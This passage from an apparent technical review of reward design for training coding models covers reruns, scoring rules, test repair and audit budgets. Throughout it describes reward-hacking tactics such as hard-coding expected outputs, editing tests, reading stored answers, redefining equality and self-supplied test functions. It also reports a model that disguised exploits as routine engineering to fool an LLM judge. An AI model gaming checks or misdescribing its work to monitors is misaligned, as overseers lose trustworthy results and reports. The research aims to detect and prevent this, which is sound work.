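D(y) = (1/m) · Σⱼ [sⱼ(y) − sⱼ(ref)]

R(y) = 1 + ½ · D(y)

Here sⱼ(y) is 1 if the agent completes follow-up task j on top of y and 0 otherwise, and sⱼ(ref) is the same for the reference. If the agent completes four of ten follow-ups on the solution and six on the reference, D is −0.2 and the reward is 0.9. A solution that fails the ordinary tests gets 0 and one that passes gets at least 0.5, so a wrong solution never gets a higher reward than a correct one.

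Subtracting the reference result adjusts for follow-ups that are hard regardless of the code. If every rollout in the group passes the ordinary tests, this subtraction makes no difference to GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway. It matters if some rollouts fail, or if the designer wants to compare scores between tasks.

The follow-up tests must accept any correct solution, so they can't call a helper function that exists only in the official fix. The designer should also leave out follow-ups that a solution has already completed, as CodeThread does. Otherwise the model could earn reward by adding features that nobody requested.

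Noise is a serious problem for such a reward. In CodeThread's roughly 2,500 pairs, the two attempts had different outcomes about 18% of the time, and human code did better by about 5 percentage points overall. For one follow-up, the difference sⱼ(y) − sⱼ(ref) is −1, 0 or 1, so at those rates its standard deviation is √(0.18 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.42, about eight times the average effect. If the follow-ups are independent, averaging ten lowers this to 0.13, still more than twice the effect, and reducing it to half the effect would take about 280 follow-ups per solution.

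The follow-ups are also expensive. A training step with 32 tasks and eight rollouts per task produces 256 solutions. If half pass the ordinary tests and each of those gets ten follow-ups, the step needs 1,280 more agent runs. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 takes an average of 6.7 minutes per coding task and costs an average of $0.44 in its fast mode. At that price, the follow-ups would cost about $563 per step, or $282,000 over 500 steps. At $3 per run, the limit that Patel and colleagues set, the total would be $1.9 million. Even if all the follow-ups in a step ran at once, they would add about 56 hours over the 500 steps. The reference needs testing only once per task, and a developer that runs its own model may pay less per run.

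Training does not need a precise score for every solution, since random errors mostly just slow it down. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify these errors if all eight rollouts pass the ordinary tests and differ only in their follow-up scores. Cursor leaves out this division when training Composer 2 because it exaggerates small differences in behaviour between equally correct rollouts. Training with a follow-up reward should probably leave it out too.

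No training run published in 2026 appears to have rewarded code based on whether later tasks that build on it succeed. *WEAVE* (2026) comes close in its choice of tasks, which follow the dependencies in a project's real development, but every part of its reward comes from tests on the submitted patch.

*CODESKILL* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to train a model to write skills, which are reusable guidance for a coding agent. Part of the reward depends on the difference between a frozen agent's results with and without a skill. Since the agent may succeed without following the skill, the method multiplies this part by a score for whether the skill contributed. A follow-up reward could add a similar safeguard by counting only tasks that use or change the solution's code.

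## Turning rerun results into a training signal

Rerunning a solution produces several results, but GRPO needs a single reward for each solution, so the designer needs a rule for combining the results. A rule that gives too much credit for partial success keeps rewarding brittle solutions, and one that is too strict rejects many correct ones.

### Three scoring rules on the same eight attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Two are genuine solutions, two are special-cased programs that list the expected outputs, and four fail. The fixed check accepts both the genuine and the special-cased programs. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted program gets an advantage of +1.

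The designer now reruns every program under ten conditions. Six change the environment, such as the Python version or the folder, and four supply new inputs. The genuine solutions pass all ten. The special-cased programs pass the six environment reruns and fail the four with new inputs, so they pass 60% overall. The other four programs fail all ten.

The designer could reward the share of reruns passed (the mean rule) or reward only a perfect record (the all-must-pass rule). A third option, the worst-case rule, is to calculate the share passed separately for each kind of change and use the lowest as the reward. With only one rerun of each kind, this is the same as the all-must-pass rule.

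| Rule | Genuine | Special-cased | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.94 |
| All must pass | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Worst case | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Under the mean rule, training still makes special-casing more likely. In this group, a special-cased program gets a positive advantage whenever it passes more than a third of its reruns.

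The mean rule does even worse on hard tasks. If the group has no genuine solutions, the two special-cased programs each get an advantage of +1.73. They would get the same advantage even if they passed only one rerun in ten, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the rewards do. Under the other two rules, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

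The rules also differ in how they treat a correct program that fails a rerun for reasons unrelated to its code. Suppose one of the two genuine solutions fails this way on one of the four new inputs.

| Rule | Genuine, passes everything | Genuine, one wrong rejection | Special-cased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.50 | +1.26 | +0.52 |
| All must pass | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Worst case | +2.03 | +1.38 | −0.57 |

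The worst-case rule does best here, but only if the special-cased programs fail almost completely on one kind of change. On a yes-or-no task, a program that lists the known cases and otherwise answers "no" would pass about half of the new inputs. Its worst-case score would then be 0.5, and its advantage in the original group would be +0.30. The rule also needs several reruns for each kind of change, because the lowest score among many small samples is mostly luck.

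RobustTests uses a compromise reward of 1.1 for passing everything, −0.1 for passing nothing, and a tenth of the share passed for anything in between. In the original group, the special-cased programs would earn 0.06 and the failed ones −0.1, which gives the special-cased programs an advantage of −0.36. The compromise would not help on the hard task, where their advantage would still be +1.73.

### How many correct solutions the strict rule loses

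If each rerun wrongly rejects a correct solution 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, requiring every rerun to pass keeps 82% of correct solutions over 10 reruns and only 36% over 50. Allowing a few failures keeps more correct solutions but also accepts more wrong programs. The table compares a correct program with one that is right on 90% of inputs. J is the difference between their chances of acceptance, which scales the training signal when errors are random.

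| Rule | Accepts the correct program | Accepts the wrong program | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reruns, all must pass | 82% | 28% | 0.53 |
| 10 reruns, one failure allowed | 98% | 67% | 0.32 |
| 50 reruns, all must pass | 36% | 0.2% | 0.36 |
| 50 reruns, three failures allowed | 98% | 14% | 0.84 |

With ten reruns, the strict rule is better. With 50, it rejects so many correct programs that its signal is weaker than with ten. Allowing three failures in 50 reruns more than doubles J.

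However, an allowance has the serious drawback of letting real bugs through. If three of the 50 conditions test an empty file, a leap year and a tie, a program that mishandles all three will still get full reward. It is usually better to repeat a failed rerun alongside the reference solution to find out why it failed. If random faults cause 2% of reruns to fail, the same rerun will fail twice in a row by chance only 0.04% of the time, so a rule that all 50 reruns must pass would keep 98% of correct solutions. A program that fails intermittently needs more than one repeat, as described earlier.

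If the 2% comes from tests with wrong expected answers, the errors are concentrated in particular tasks and repetition does not help. With 50 tests per task, 64% of tasks would contain at least one faulty test, and the all-must-pass rule would reject every correct solution to those tasks.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

*Rate or Fate?* gives a formula for how random errors affect GRPO. Let p be the share of the model's attempts at a task that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version, p changes over time at the rate

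dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, wrong attempts become rarer during training and eventually disappear. If J is zero, their share doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, it grows until they dominate. For a given sign, the size of J affects how fast the model learns but not the final outcome. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks confirmed that learning changes direction at J = 0.

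With a fixed number of training steps, slower learning still lowers accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in those experiments scored 20.8 with a clean reward. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. If two rules have the same J, a designer should therefore probably choose the stricter one.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error in the test results is tolerable during training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and flipped some of the results. In the main experiment, they flipped either all or none of the results for each group of attempts. On 90 other problems, the model trained without errors scored 0.890. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, flipping 30% lowered it by about two, and flipping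 40% or more lowered it substantially. The estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Some models tolerate reward errors better than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the reward flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

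Flipping a whole group does limited harm because it reverses every advantage exactly. If it happens with probability 0.2, the average advantage is still 60% of its original size and points the right way. Errors that affect individual attempts can instead change which attempt looks best. Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds by flipping 10% of individual test results:

| How the errors fall | Final score |
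|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 |
| The same test flips for every attempt in the group | 0.881 |
| Each result flips separately | 0.852 |

Each of the last two rows comes from only two runs, but the pattern suggests that all attempts at a task should face the same rerun conditions. If one shared condition is faulty and rejects everything, the mean rule lowers the reward by the same amount for every program that would have passed a working version of it. The all-must-pass rule gives every attempt zero, so the model learns nothing from the task on that visit. If each attempt had its own conditions, the fault might hit one genuine solution and spare another, and training would push the model away from the first and towards the second.

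### Persistent errors can teach the wrong thing

Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiments do not cover errors that a check makes persistently. Whether a persistent error does damage depends on what else the model tends to do when it triggers the error. Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. A negative value means that these outputs are usually worse than the rest. In their arithmetic experiments, rewarding a common trigger whose conditional advantage was negative made accuracy collapse. Rewarding a common trigger with a positive conditional advantage mostly stopped further improvement, since the model could get the reward without getting better at the task.

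The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much a checker harmed training. A checker that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer errors at the start. The one-sided error probably trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A rerun often catches a shortcut only some of the time, but another experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that this can be enough to stop a model from exploiting it. Accuracy had collapsed when the checker accepted every answer containing "python". When the checker accepted such answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

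This result may not carry over to hard tasks. The models in the experiment solved about a fifth of the problems before training, so training could reward honest answers over the shortcut. If a group contains no correct solution, a shortcut that passes its reruns gets a large positive advantage. If every attempt in the group fails, each gets zero advantage. On average, training therefore still favours the shortcut, however rarely it passes.

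Occasionally using a perfect checker also helps. Using one on every tenth training step was enough to keep models improving when the faulty checker would otherwise have stopped them. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

Persistent false negatives are usually less harmful, because the model can learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected all answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy still improved. Similarly, if a faulty rerun rejects every program that uses a certain library, the model may switch to another, though its programs will be worse if the rejected library was the best choice. The model can't adapt this way if the rerun rejects every correct program.

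Natural errors can also be persistent. Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with real execution. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. They did one run with each judge, but the result supports running code whenever possible.

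### Repairing the test while training continues

When a rerun exposes a bad solution, the obvious response is to lower its reward. Another option is to leave the reward alone and use the solution to repair the test. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, a November paper from Tencent, compare these approaches. Their method works as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The current tests score the attempts as usual.
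2. Five detectors examine every attempt that passed.
3. If a detector flags an attempt, the system puts it in a repair queue. Otherwise it stores the attempt as a presumably correct solution.
4. GRPO updates the model with the unchanged rewards.
5. A second model, Qwen3-32B, gets up to three tries at changing the test environment so that the flagged attempt fails.
6. If a repair passes three validation gates, it takes effect from the next step.

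Two of the detectors rerun the solution. One replays it in a clean sandbox without the workspace's data files or extra environment variables. It compares outputs as text, so a solution can't pass by returning an object that compares equal to everything. The other uses differential fuzzing. It generates five valid new inputs from the task description and compares the outputs of the attempts that passed. If the outputs differ, it sends representative programs to the repair model. It also looks for cases where all the attempts produce the same output but that output violates the description.

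The remaining detectors check for edits to tests or their settings, for programs that read data files or unusual environment variables, and for tricks such as redefining equality or exiting early.

The repair model can lock the tests, move exposed answers out of reach, run the checks in a separate process or add new tests. For a new test, the reference solution supplies the expected output. The three gates are:

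- The task description, the function signatures and the existing scored assertions must stay intact.
- The flagged solution must now fail.
- The reference solution and the stored correct solutions must still pass.

These gates also protect against false alarms. If the flagged solution is correct, a repair has to make it fail while other correct solutions pass, which is impossible as long as the tests treat all correct solutions alike. In two of the runs, the detectors raised 448 false alarms among 29,709 correct solutions, and the gates rejected every resulting repair.

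The protection is weaker when a task allows several answers. A new test could require a detail of the reference's behaviour that the task never stated, as many tests in Rajan's audit would have done. A correct solution that differed in that detail would fail, the reference would pass, and the repair would clear the second and third gates. This is less likely in Lu and colleagues' experiments, which use programming problems with definite expected outputs.

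### Lowering the reward, ignoring the attempt or repairing the test

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 160 steps on 256 small Python repositories. The repositories were divided into eight families of 32, and each family had its own weakness, such as editable tests or expected answers left in the workspace. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the task's tests but failed a separate grader that was not used in training.

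Three of the runs used the same four detectors, all except differential fuzzing, but handled a flagged attempt differently. The first gave it zero reward. The second masked it, so the update ignored it. The third repaired the test and copied the repair to similar repositories.

The researchers then tested each model on 120 new tasks whose weaknesses had not been fixed. Pass@8 is the share of tasks where at least one of eight attempts was truly correct. Brackets show 95% intervals.

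| Response to a flagged attempt | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% [14.2, 29.2] |
| Zero reward | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% [30.0, 46.7] |
| Masking | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% [30.8, 49.2] |
| Repair | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% [37.5, 55.0] |

All three responses almost eliminated hacking and greatly improved the model's ability to solve new tasks. Without a response, the model ended slightly below its starting score of 24.2%. The zero-reward run is closest to an ordinary rerun reward, since a solution that fails the clean replay receives no reward. Its result is therefore good evidence that such a reward can work when the detectors cover the weaknesses in the training tasks.

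The advantage of repair over the other two responses is much less certain. On 120 tasks, repair leads masking by eight tasks and zero reward by ten. The intervals overlap, but this alone does not rule out a difference, because all the models faced the same tasks. A paired test, which compares the models task by task, gives p = 0.043 against masking and p = 0.015 against zero reward. However, every training run used the same random seed, so neither the intervals nor the p-values measure how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

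Another result suggests they could change a lot. When Lu and colleagues delayed each repair by 50 steps, hacking during training stayed at 0.38%, but Pass@8 was only 39.2%, compared with 45.0% for a 20-step delay. The longer delay may have lowered Pass@8, or the difference may be mostly due to chance.

Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker result for zero reward to false alarms. Some correct programs were too slow for the clean replay, and the penalty applied to more than ten times as many correct solutions as hacks, which at a hacking rate of 0.14% means more than 570 correct solutions. The replay had a limit of 8 seconds, while the ordinary check allowed 30 seconds for the full suite. Giving both the same limit might remove much of the disadvantage, but none of the runs used equal limits.

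Their explanation for masking is less convincing. They say that exploits dominated the attempts at hard tasks, which left 18.2% of groups without differences in reward to learn from. That is about 466 groups, but the run contained only about 94 hacks, so most of those groups must have lacked reward differences for another reason, such as false alarms or tasks that no attempt solved.

The experiment also tested the detectors under favourable conditions. The detectors suited the weaknesses the researchers had built into the tasks. The model had seen thousands of hacks before training, which probably made exploits appear sooner than they would in a model that had to discover them. The tasks involved editing a small repository in a single turn, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours with databases or outside services. The model was also small by current standards, and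 a stronger one might find exploits that these detectors miss.

### Judges, early repairs and late repairs

Lu and colleagues also tried removing every task in which a detector flagged an attempt. This discarded 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55. One false alarm among 16 attempts was enough to remove a task, and the model learned to hack the remaining tasks.

In two other runs, Qwen3-32B judged whether each attempt was a hack, and flagged attempts got zero reward. When the judge saw the model's reasoning and comments, hacking reached 39.6%, slightly more than when nothing was done about hacking. The model learned to describe exploits as ordinary engineering. For example, it loaded the stored test answers and called this preheating a cache. After step 67, the judge caught fewer than 1% of hacks.

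When the judge saw only the code without comments, hacking fell to 0.25% and Pass@8 rose to 39.2%. But without the explanations, it misclassified 5.6% of correct solutions as hacks, about 86 for every real hack it caught. The detectors that run the code are not affected by how the model describes its work.

Repairing tasks before training may provide most of the benefit. When the repair model examined every task in advance, it fixed only nine, and hacking still averaged 37.2%. When the system also copied those repairs to similar repositories, it protected 192 of the 256 tasks. Hacking fell to 0.05%, and Pass@8 reached 41.7%, with six fewer tasks solved than with repair during training. The early repairs missed two families of weaknesses, which repair during training found once the model being trained began to exploit them.

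Copying also cut the number of repairs the repair model had to write from 82 to 11. The full online method secured all 256 repositories with those 11 repairs and 341 copies. Without copying, Pass@8 was 44.2%. The method worked about as well without reference solutions, using stored solutions in the third gate instead (45.8%). Adding a trusted grader for 30% of attempts, as in the budgeted audits with penalties discussed in the next section, gave a Pass@8 of 40.0%.

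Starting online repair late was much less effective. Lu and colleagues applied it for 80 steps to a model that had already learned to hack. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on new tasks with open weaknesses. It had stopped only where the repaired tests made hacking fail. A designer who adds reruns halfway through training should therefore consider restarting from an earlier version of the model.

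### A formula that works for 3 and 7

A separate experiment tested the fifth detector, differential fuzzing, on 32 repositories that were well protected against tampering. Their only weakness was that each had just two or three visible test cases.

One task gives a whole number a and asks for the largest possible value of

gcd(a XOR b, a AND b)

over all whole numbers b from 1 to a − 1. Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, and XOR and AND compare the binary digits of the two numbers. XOR gives a 1 where the digits differ, and AND gives a 1 where both are 1.

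The two visible tests use a = 3 and a = 7, and the right answer to both is 1. The model wrote a program that returns 1 whenever a is one less than a power of two, as 3, 7, 15 and 31 are. It passes both tests but fails for 15. With b = 5, the calculation is:

| | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 1111 |
| b | 5 | 0101 |
| a XOR b | 10 | 1010 |
| a AND b | 5 | 0101 |

The greatest common divisor of 10 and 5 is 5, which is the right answer for a = 15. For numbers of this form, the answer is always the largest divisor of a other than a itself. This divisor is 1 for 3 and 7 because they are prime, so the wrong formula happens to work in those two test cases.

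The program doesn't touch any protected file and gives the same output in a clean sandbox, so the first four detectors miss it. If the fuzzing detector tries 15, and another attempt that passed the visible tests returns 5, the two programs' outputs differ. The reference solution also returns 5, which confirms that 5 is correct. The repair model then adds this case to the tests, so the formula fails them and the reference still passes.

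Five random numbers between 1 and 1,000 would expose the error only about 2% of the time, because only 15, 63, 255 and 511 trigger it. A designer therefore needs inputs that fit the structure of the task, or a model that can suggest them. If every attempt uses the same wrong formula, the answers will also agree, and the detector has to identify the error from the task description.

Lu and colleagues trained on these tasks for 60 steps under three conditions:

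| Detectors | Repairs made | Hacks during training | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| First four only | 1 | 22.2% | 35.0% |
| All five | 88 | 2.1% | 35.0% |

Finding the weaknesses was evidently harder than repairing them. In a separate trial, the repair model strengthened the tests for 30 of the 32 tasks when asked directly. During training with the first four detectors, it made only one repair because the detectors almost never flagged anything.

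The fall from 22.3% to 2.1% is large, but these figures include every wrong program that passed the visible tests, even honest mistakes. Differential fuzzing also had no clear effect on the model's ability to solve new tasks. Pass@8 was 35.0% with or without it, and the share solved at the first attempt rose only from 13.7% to 13.9%. Thirty-two tasks and 60 steps may be too few to show a benefit, though Zhang's longer runs with weak test suites also showed almost no effect on held-out accuracy.

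## Keeping the cost of reruns down

Rerunning a short Python program takes very little time or compute, but a coding agent's patch may need a fresh sandbox and several minutes of tests for each rerun. The designer therefore has to decide how many reruns are practical and which solutions should get them.

### A cost model

Let N be the number of rollouts in the whole training run, s the share that pass the fixed check, k the number of reruns per passing solution, t the seconds per rerun, and m the number of sandboxes that run at once. Then

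executions = N · s · k

added hours = N · s · k · t / (3,600 · m)

A training run of 160 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 40,960 rollouts. Rerunning each one eight times takes 327,680 executions. If 20% of rollouts pass and only those are rerun, the number drops to 65,536.

Du and colleagues published times from 3,699 training attempts on repository tasks. Setting up a sandbox took 21.6 seconds on average and running the tests took 35.9, so a rerun in a fresh sandbox takes about 57.5 seconds. Some tests take minutes, and *VerlTool* (2025), a training framework for agents that use tools, allows up to 300 seconds to compute a reward on such tasks. The table shows the total sandbox time.

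| Time per rerun | Rerun every rollout | Rerun only the 20% that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (short program) | 91 hours | 18 hours |
| 57.5 seconds (average repository task) | 5,234 hours | 1,047 hours |
| 300 seconds (slow repository task) | 27,307 hours | 5,461 hours |

With 256 sandboxes, 1,047 hours of work takes about four hours and 5,461 takes about 21.

An average attempt in Du and colleagues' system lasted 920 seconds, and the agent was working for almost all of that time. At 57.5 seconds per rerun, rerunning each passing solution eight times adds 10% to the total sandbox time, and rerunning every solution eight times adds 50%. The percentage increase in cost is smaller, because the agent also uses expensive GPUs while it works and most tests don't need them.

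The pass rate in repository training may be higher than 20%, though. Du and colleagues selected tasks that a model had solved in one to three of four tries. If half the rollouts pass, the reruns add 25%, and that figure rises as the model improves.

### What each saving gives up

Rerunning only the solutions that pass the fixed check saves the most, but a correct solution that fails the check is never rerun. Rerunning a small random sample of the failures would show how often the check rejects correct solutions.

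Stopping at the first failure works only with the all-must-pass rule, because the other scoring rules need every verdict. The saving is limited because a correct solution still needs all eight reruns. If a quarter of the passing solutions are wrong and each rerun catches a wrong one 40% of the time, the average falls only from 8 reruns to 6.6. *VStress* (2026), which studies repeated calls to a verifier, also reports a small saving from stopping early. Taking the majority of five calls raised the trained model's held-out score from 0.613 to 0.643. A rule that could stop early scored 0.641 but saved only 6% of the calls.

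Rerunning each solution under two of the eight conditions, drawn at random, reduces the number of reruns by 75%. A program that fails under four of the eight then passes 21% of the time, and one that fails under only one passes 75% of the time. Drawing a new pair each time training returns to a task keeps either program from passing every time, but all attempts at the task during one visit should face the same pair.

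Removing redundant tests is a good way to save computation when many tests catch the same wrong programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a coding agent's first 10 test inputs covered 73% of a pool of buggy solutions, the first 20 covered 85%, and the first 50 covered 95%. Allowing 60 inputs did not increase coverage, possibly because the suites had only 44 inputs on average. But a test that looks redundant for known bugs may be the only one that catches a new bug.

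Running the checks asynchronously reduces waiting, though not the number of executions. Each agent's reruns can start as soon as it finishes, while the others are still working. Half of Du and colleagues' test runs finished within 4.1 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15 minutes. A step with 51 passing solutions needs about 410 reruns. If slow runs occur independently, 98% of such steps will include at least one rerun that takes over 15 minutes.

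Fully asynchronous training also lets the model update without waiting for the slowest attempts. Du and colleagues completed seven training steps this way in the time synchronous training took to complete three. After correcting for a difference in GPU speed, they estimate that each step takes 1.0 hour instead of 1.9. But some of the rewards are then for attempts made by a slightly older version of the model.

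Reducing sandbox setup can also save time. The main bottleneck in *VerlTool* was disk access while Docker, the software that runs the sandboxes, was starting up. Du and colleagues made setup about 33 times faster at the median by preparing task images in advance. Several reruns could also share one sandbox, but files left by one run might then affect the next.

### Predicting the verdict instead of running the code

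*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explore a repository and predict whether a patch would pass the hidden tests. Given one correct and one wrong patch, the model would score the correct one higher about 81% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 72% on a benchmark with several programming languages.

An agent trained with the predictions as its reward solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% after training on real test results. The agent already solved 60.6% before reinforcement learning, so the similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem that predictions can replace real tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, training on the predictions raised the score from 47.7% to 50.0%, and training on real test results raised it to 51.3%.

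The predictor doesn't save much time either, since it took about three minutes per solution, longer than the average rerun in Du and colleagues' system. Its main benefit is that nobody has to build a working environment for each repository. Zeng and colleagues trained it to agree with test results, so it is likely to accept the same brittle solutions as the tests do.

Using prediction only to decide which new tests are worth running takes less compute. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict whether a new test will run, cover more code and catch more of the bugs inserted on purpose. The model's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69. That may be good enough to decide which tests to try first, but not to replace running them.

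Since the agent's work uses more compute than the reruns, shortening it could save more. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops attempts early and has a language model score the unfinished work. Compared with training on complete attempts, this used 52.7% fewer tokens, and the agent solved 51.6% of test tasks rather than 49.7%. However, the scores agreed with the final test results on only about 60 to 65% of pairs of attempts, and an unfinished attempt leaves no solution to rerun. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) abandons a group of attempts once the first few suggest that all will get the same reward. On mathematics and planning tasks, this used 22% fewer attempts than a standard method that samples extra tasks and discards the uninformative ones.

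### Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

If the budget covers checks on only some of the passing solutions, the designer has to choose which. *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, an October 2026 preprint by Li, Wang and colleagues, studies this choice. In its setup, a weak check scores every attempt, a strong check audits some of those that pass, and a hack is a solution that passes the weak check but fails the strong one.

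Their method sets the budget as a share of all passing solutions in the training step:

1. Sort the groups by their number of passing attempts, leaving out groups with none.
2. Start with the group that has the fewest, and audit every passing attempt in it.
3. Continue with the next group until the budget runs out. If a group needs more checks than remain, audit it with a probability that keeps the expected cost on budget.

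The reason for this order is that a hack gains most when few other attempts pass. In a group of K attempts with k passes, an uncaught hack has the advantage

A = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k))

This formula uses the sample standard deviation, so the values differ slightly from those in earlier examples. With 16 attempts, the hack's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if eight attempts pass, and 0.25 if 15 pass. A group with few passes also takes little work to audit completely.

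Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the smallest total advantage on hacks among methods that choose whole groups by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. They assume that a check is worth at least as much in a group with few passes as in one with many.

### The reflected reward

Let a be the weak check's reward for a pass and b its reward for a well-formed solution that fails. Li and colleagues give a caught hack 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it, instead of giving it b like any other failure. With the usual rewards of 1 and 0, a caught hack would get −1.

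Suppose four of 16 attempts are hacks and the other 12 fail. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If an audit catches all four hacks and they receive b, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If they receive 2b − a instead, each hack has an advantage of −1.68 and each failure +0.56, so the model learns to avoid the hack even though no attempt solved the task.

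The reward given to caught hacks matters because most hacks go unaudited and still earn full reward. In one experiment that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, the hacking rate was 46.4% when caught hacks received b and 0.04% when they received 2b − a.

### Results in two environments

Both environments have a known exploit:

- In LeetCode, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems. The grader runs a function called `run_tests` if the submission defines one, so the model can supply its own tests. The strong check is the real test suite. Here a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, so a caught hack gets −2.5.
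- In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. The strong check uses the original numbers and target. Here a = 1.2 and b = 0.2, so a caught hack gets −0.8.

Each run started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its attempts. Runs lasted 40 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. The budget was 33% of passes in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. The table shows the last ten steps of one run of each kind, all with the reflected reward.

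| Solutions audited | LeetCode hacks | LeetCode correct | Countdown hacks | Countdown correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in random order | 36.3% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 40.4% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 0.1% | 41.8% | 0.1% | 43.2% |
| Every pass | 0.0% | 43.9% | 0.1% | 48.1% |

Without audits, hacking in LeetCode reached 53.4%. The pattern was the same in two further LeetCode runs of each kind, where hacking was at most 0.2% when the groups with the fewest passes came first and at least 45% when the order was random. Putting the groups with the fewest passes first also used about half as many strong checks as random order (1,385 compared with 2,451 in the first run), because the number of passes fell as hacking disappeared.

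In LeetCode, a 20% budget reduced hacking to 0.1% and 0.3% in two runs, but a 10% budget left it at 40.2% and 45.0%. The 10% budget also barely reduced the number of strong checks, with 801 in its first run compared with roughly 850 at 20%.

This fits a proof by Moya and colleagues that auditing some answers can reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers, provided the correction outweighs the push from the weak check. In one run, multiplying the correction in the audited groups by 3.1 made the 10% budget work, with 456 strong checks and 0.04% hacking. Making the penalty itself much larger suppressed hacking for only about 15 steps.

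A designer can estimate beforehand whether a budget is large enough. For 39 runs, Li and colleagues used each run's starting model to calculate the total advantage that would remain on hacks over about 1,000 prompts. The sign of this total matched the outcome in 33 runs. They made predictions in advance for only 16 of the 39 runs, and 13 of those predictions were correct.

In Countdown-Code, the limited audits used 28% as many strong checks as auditing every pass. Across three pairs of runs, the two methods' held-out accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points and was the same on average. The full audit did better on the training tasks in two of the three pairs, by 4.8 and 1.8 points, so the methods are close but not clearly equal.

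Another approach audits at random and enlarges each correction to make up for the unaudited hacks. The corrections match those of a full audit on average, but individual ones are large and irregular. In Countdown-Code, two versions of this method also reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but held-out accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than when the audited groups were chosen by number of passes.

### Where the audit results may not apply

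The strong check took little compute in both environments, and Li and colleagues assumed it was reliable. They did not test one that needed a lot of compute or was faulty. They also trained only small models, for 40 steps, on tasks with one dominant exploit.

The reliability assumption is a serious problem for reruns. If only one of 16 attempts passes, and that correct program then fails because the rerun is faulty, the reflected reward gives the program an advantage of −3.75. A reward of zero would only have removed the group from training. Because the method starts with hard tasks, it would often penalize rare correct solutions in this way. A designer should therefore repeat a failed rerun alongside the reference solution before giving a negative reward.

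When reruns are reliable, auditing only some of the passing solutions saves a lot of computation. In the cost model, auditing a third of them lowers the number of executions from 65,536 to about 21,800. These executions add 3.3% to the sandbox time of a repository run, compared with 10% when every passing solution is audited.

### When to improve the fixed tests instead

Reruns cost money in every training run, while a better test suite costs money mainly once. Reruns are the more expensive option when

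N · s · k · t · c · r > T · F

where c is the price of a sandbox per second, r the number of training runs that use the tasks, T the number of tasks, and F the cost of writing and checking better tests for one task.

If a sandbox costs $0.10 per hour and automatically written tests cost $2 per task, better tests for 256 tasks cost $512, while the 65,536 reruns cost $105 at 57.5 seconds each. For a single training run, reruns become more expensive than the tests when each takes more than about 281 seconds. If the developer uses the same tasks in five training runs, that threshold falls to 56 seconds, about the average for Du and colleagues' repository tasks. If the tests require an hour of an engineer's time per task, reruns are much cheaper in all of these cases.

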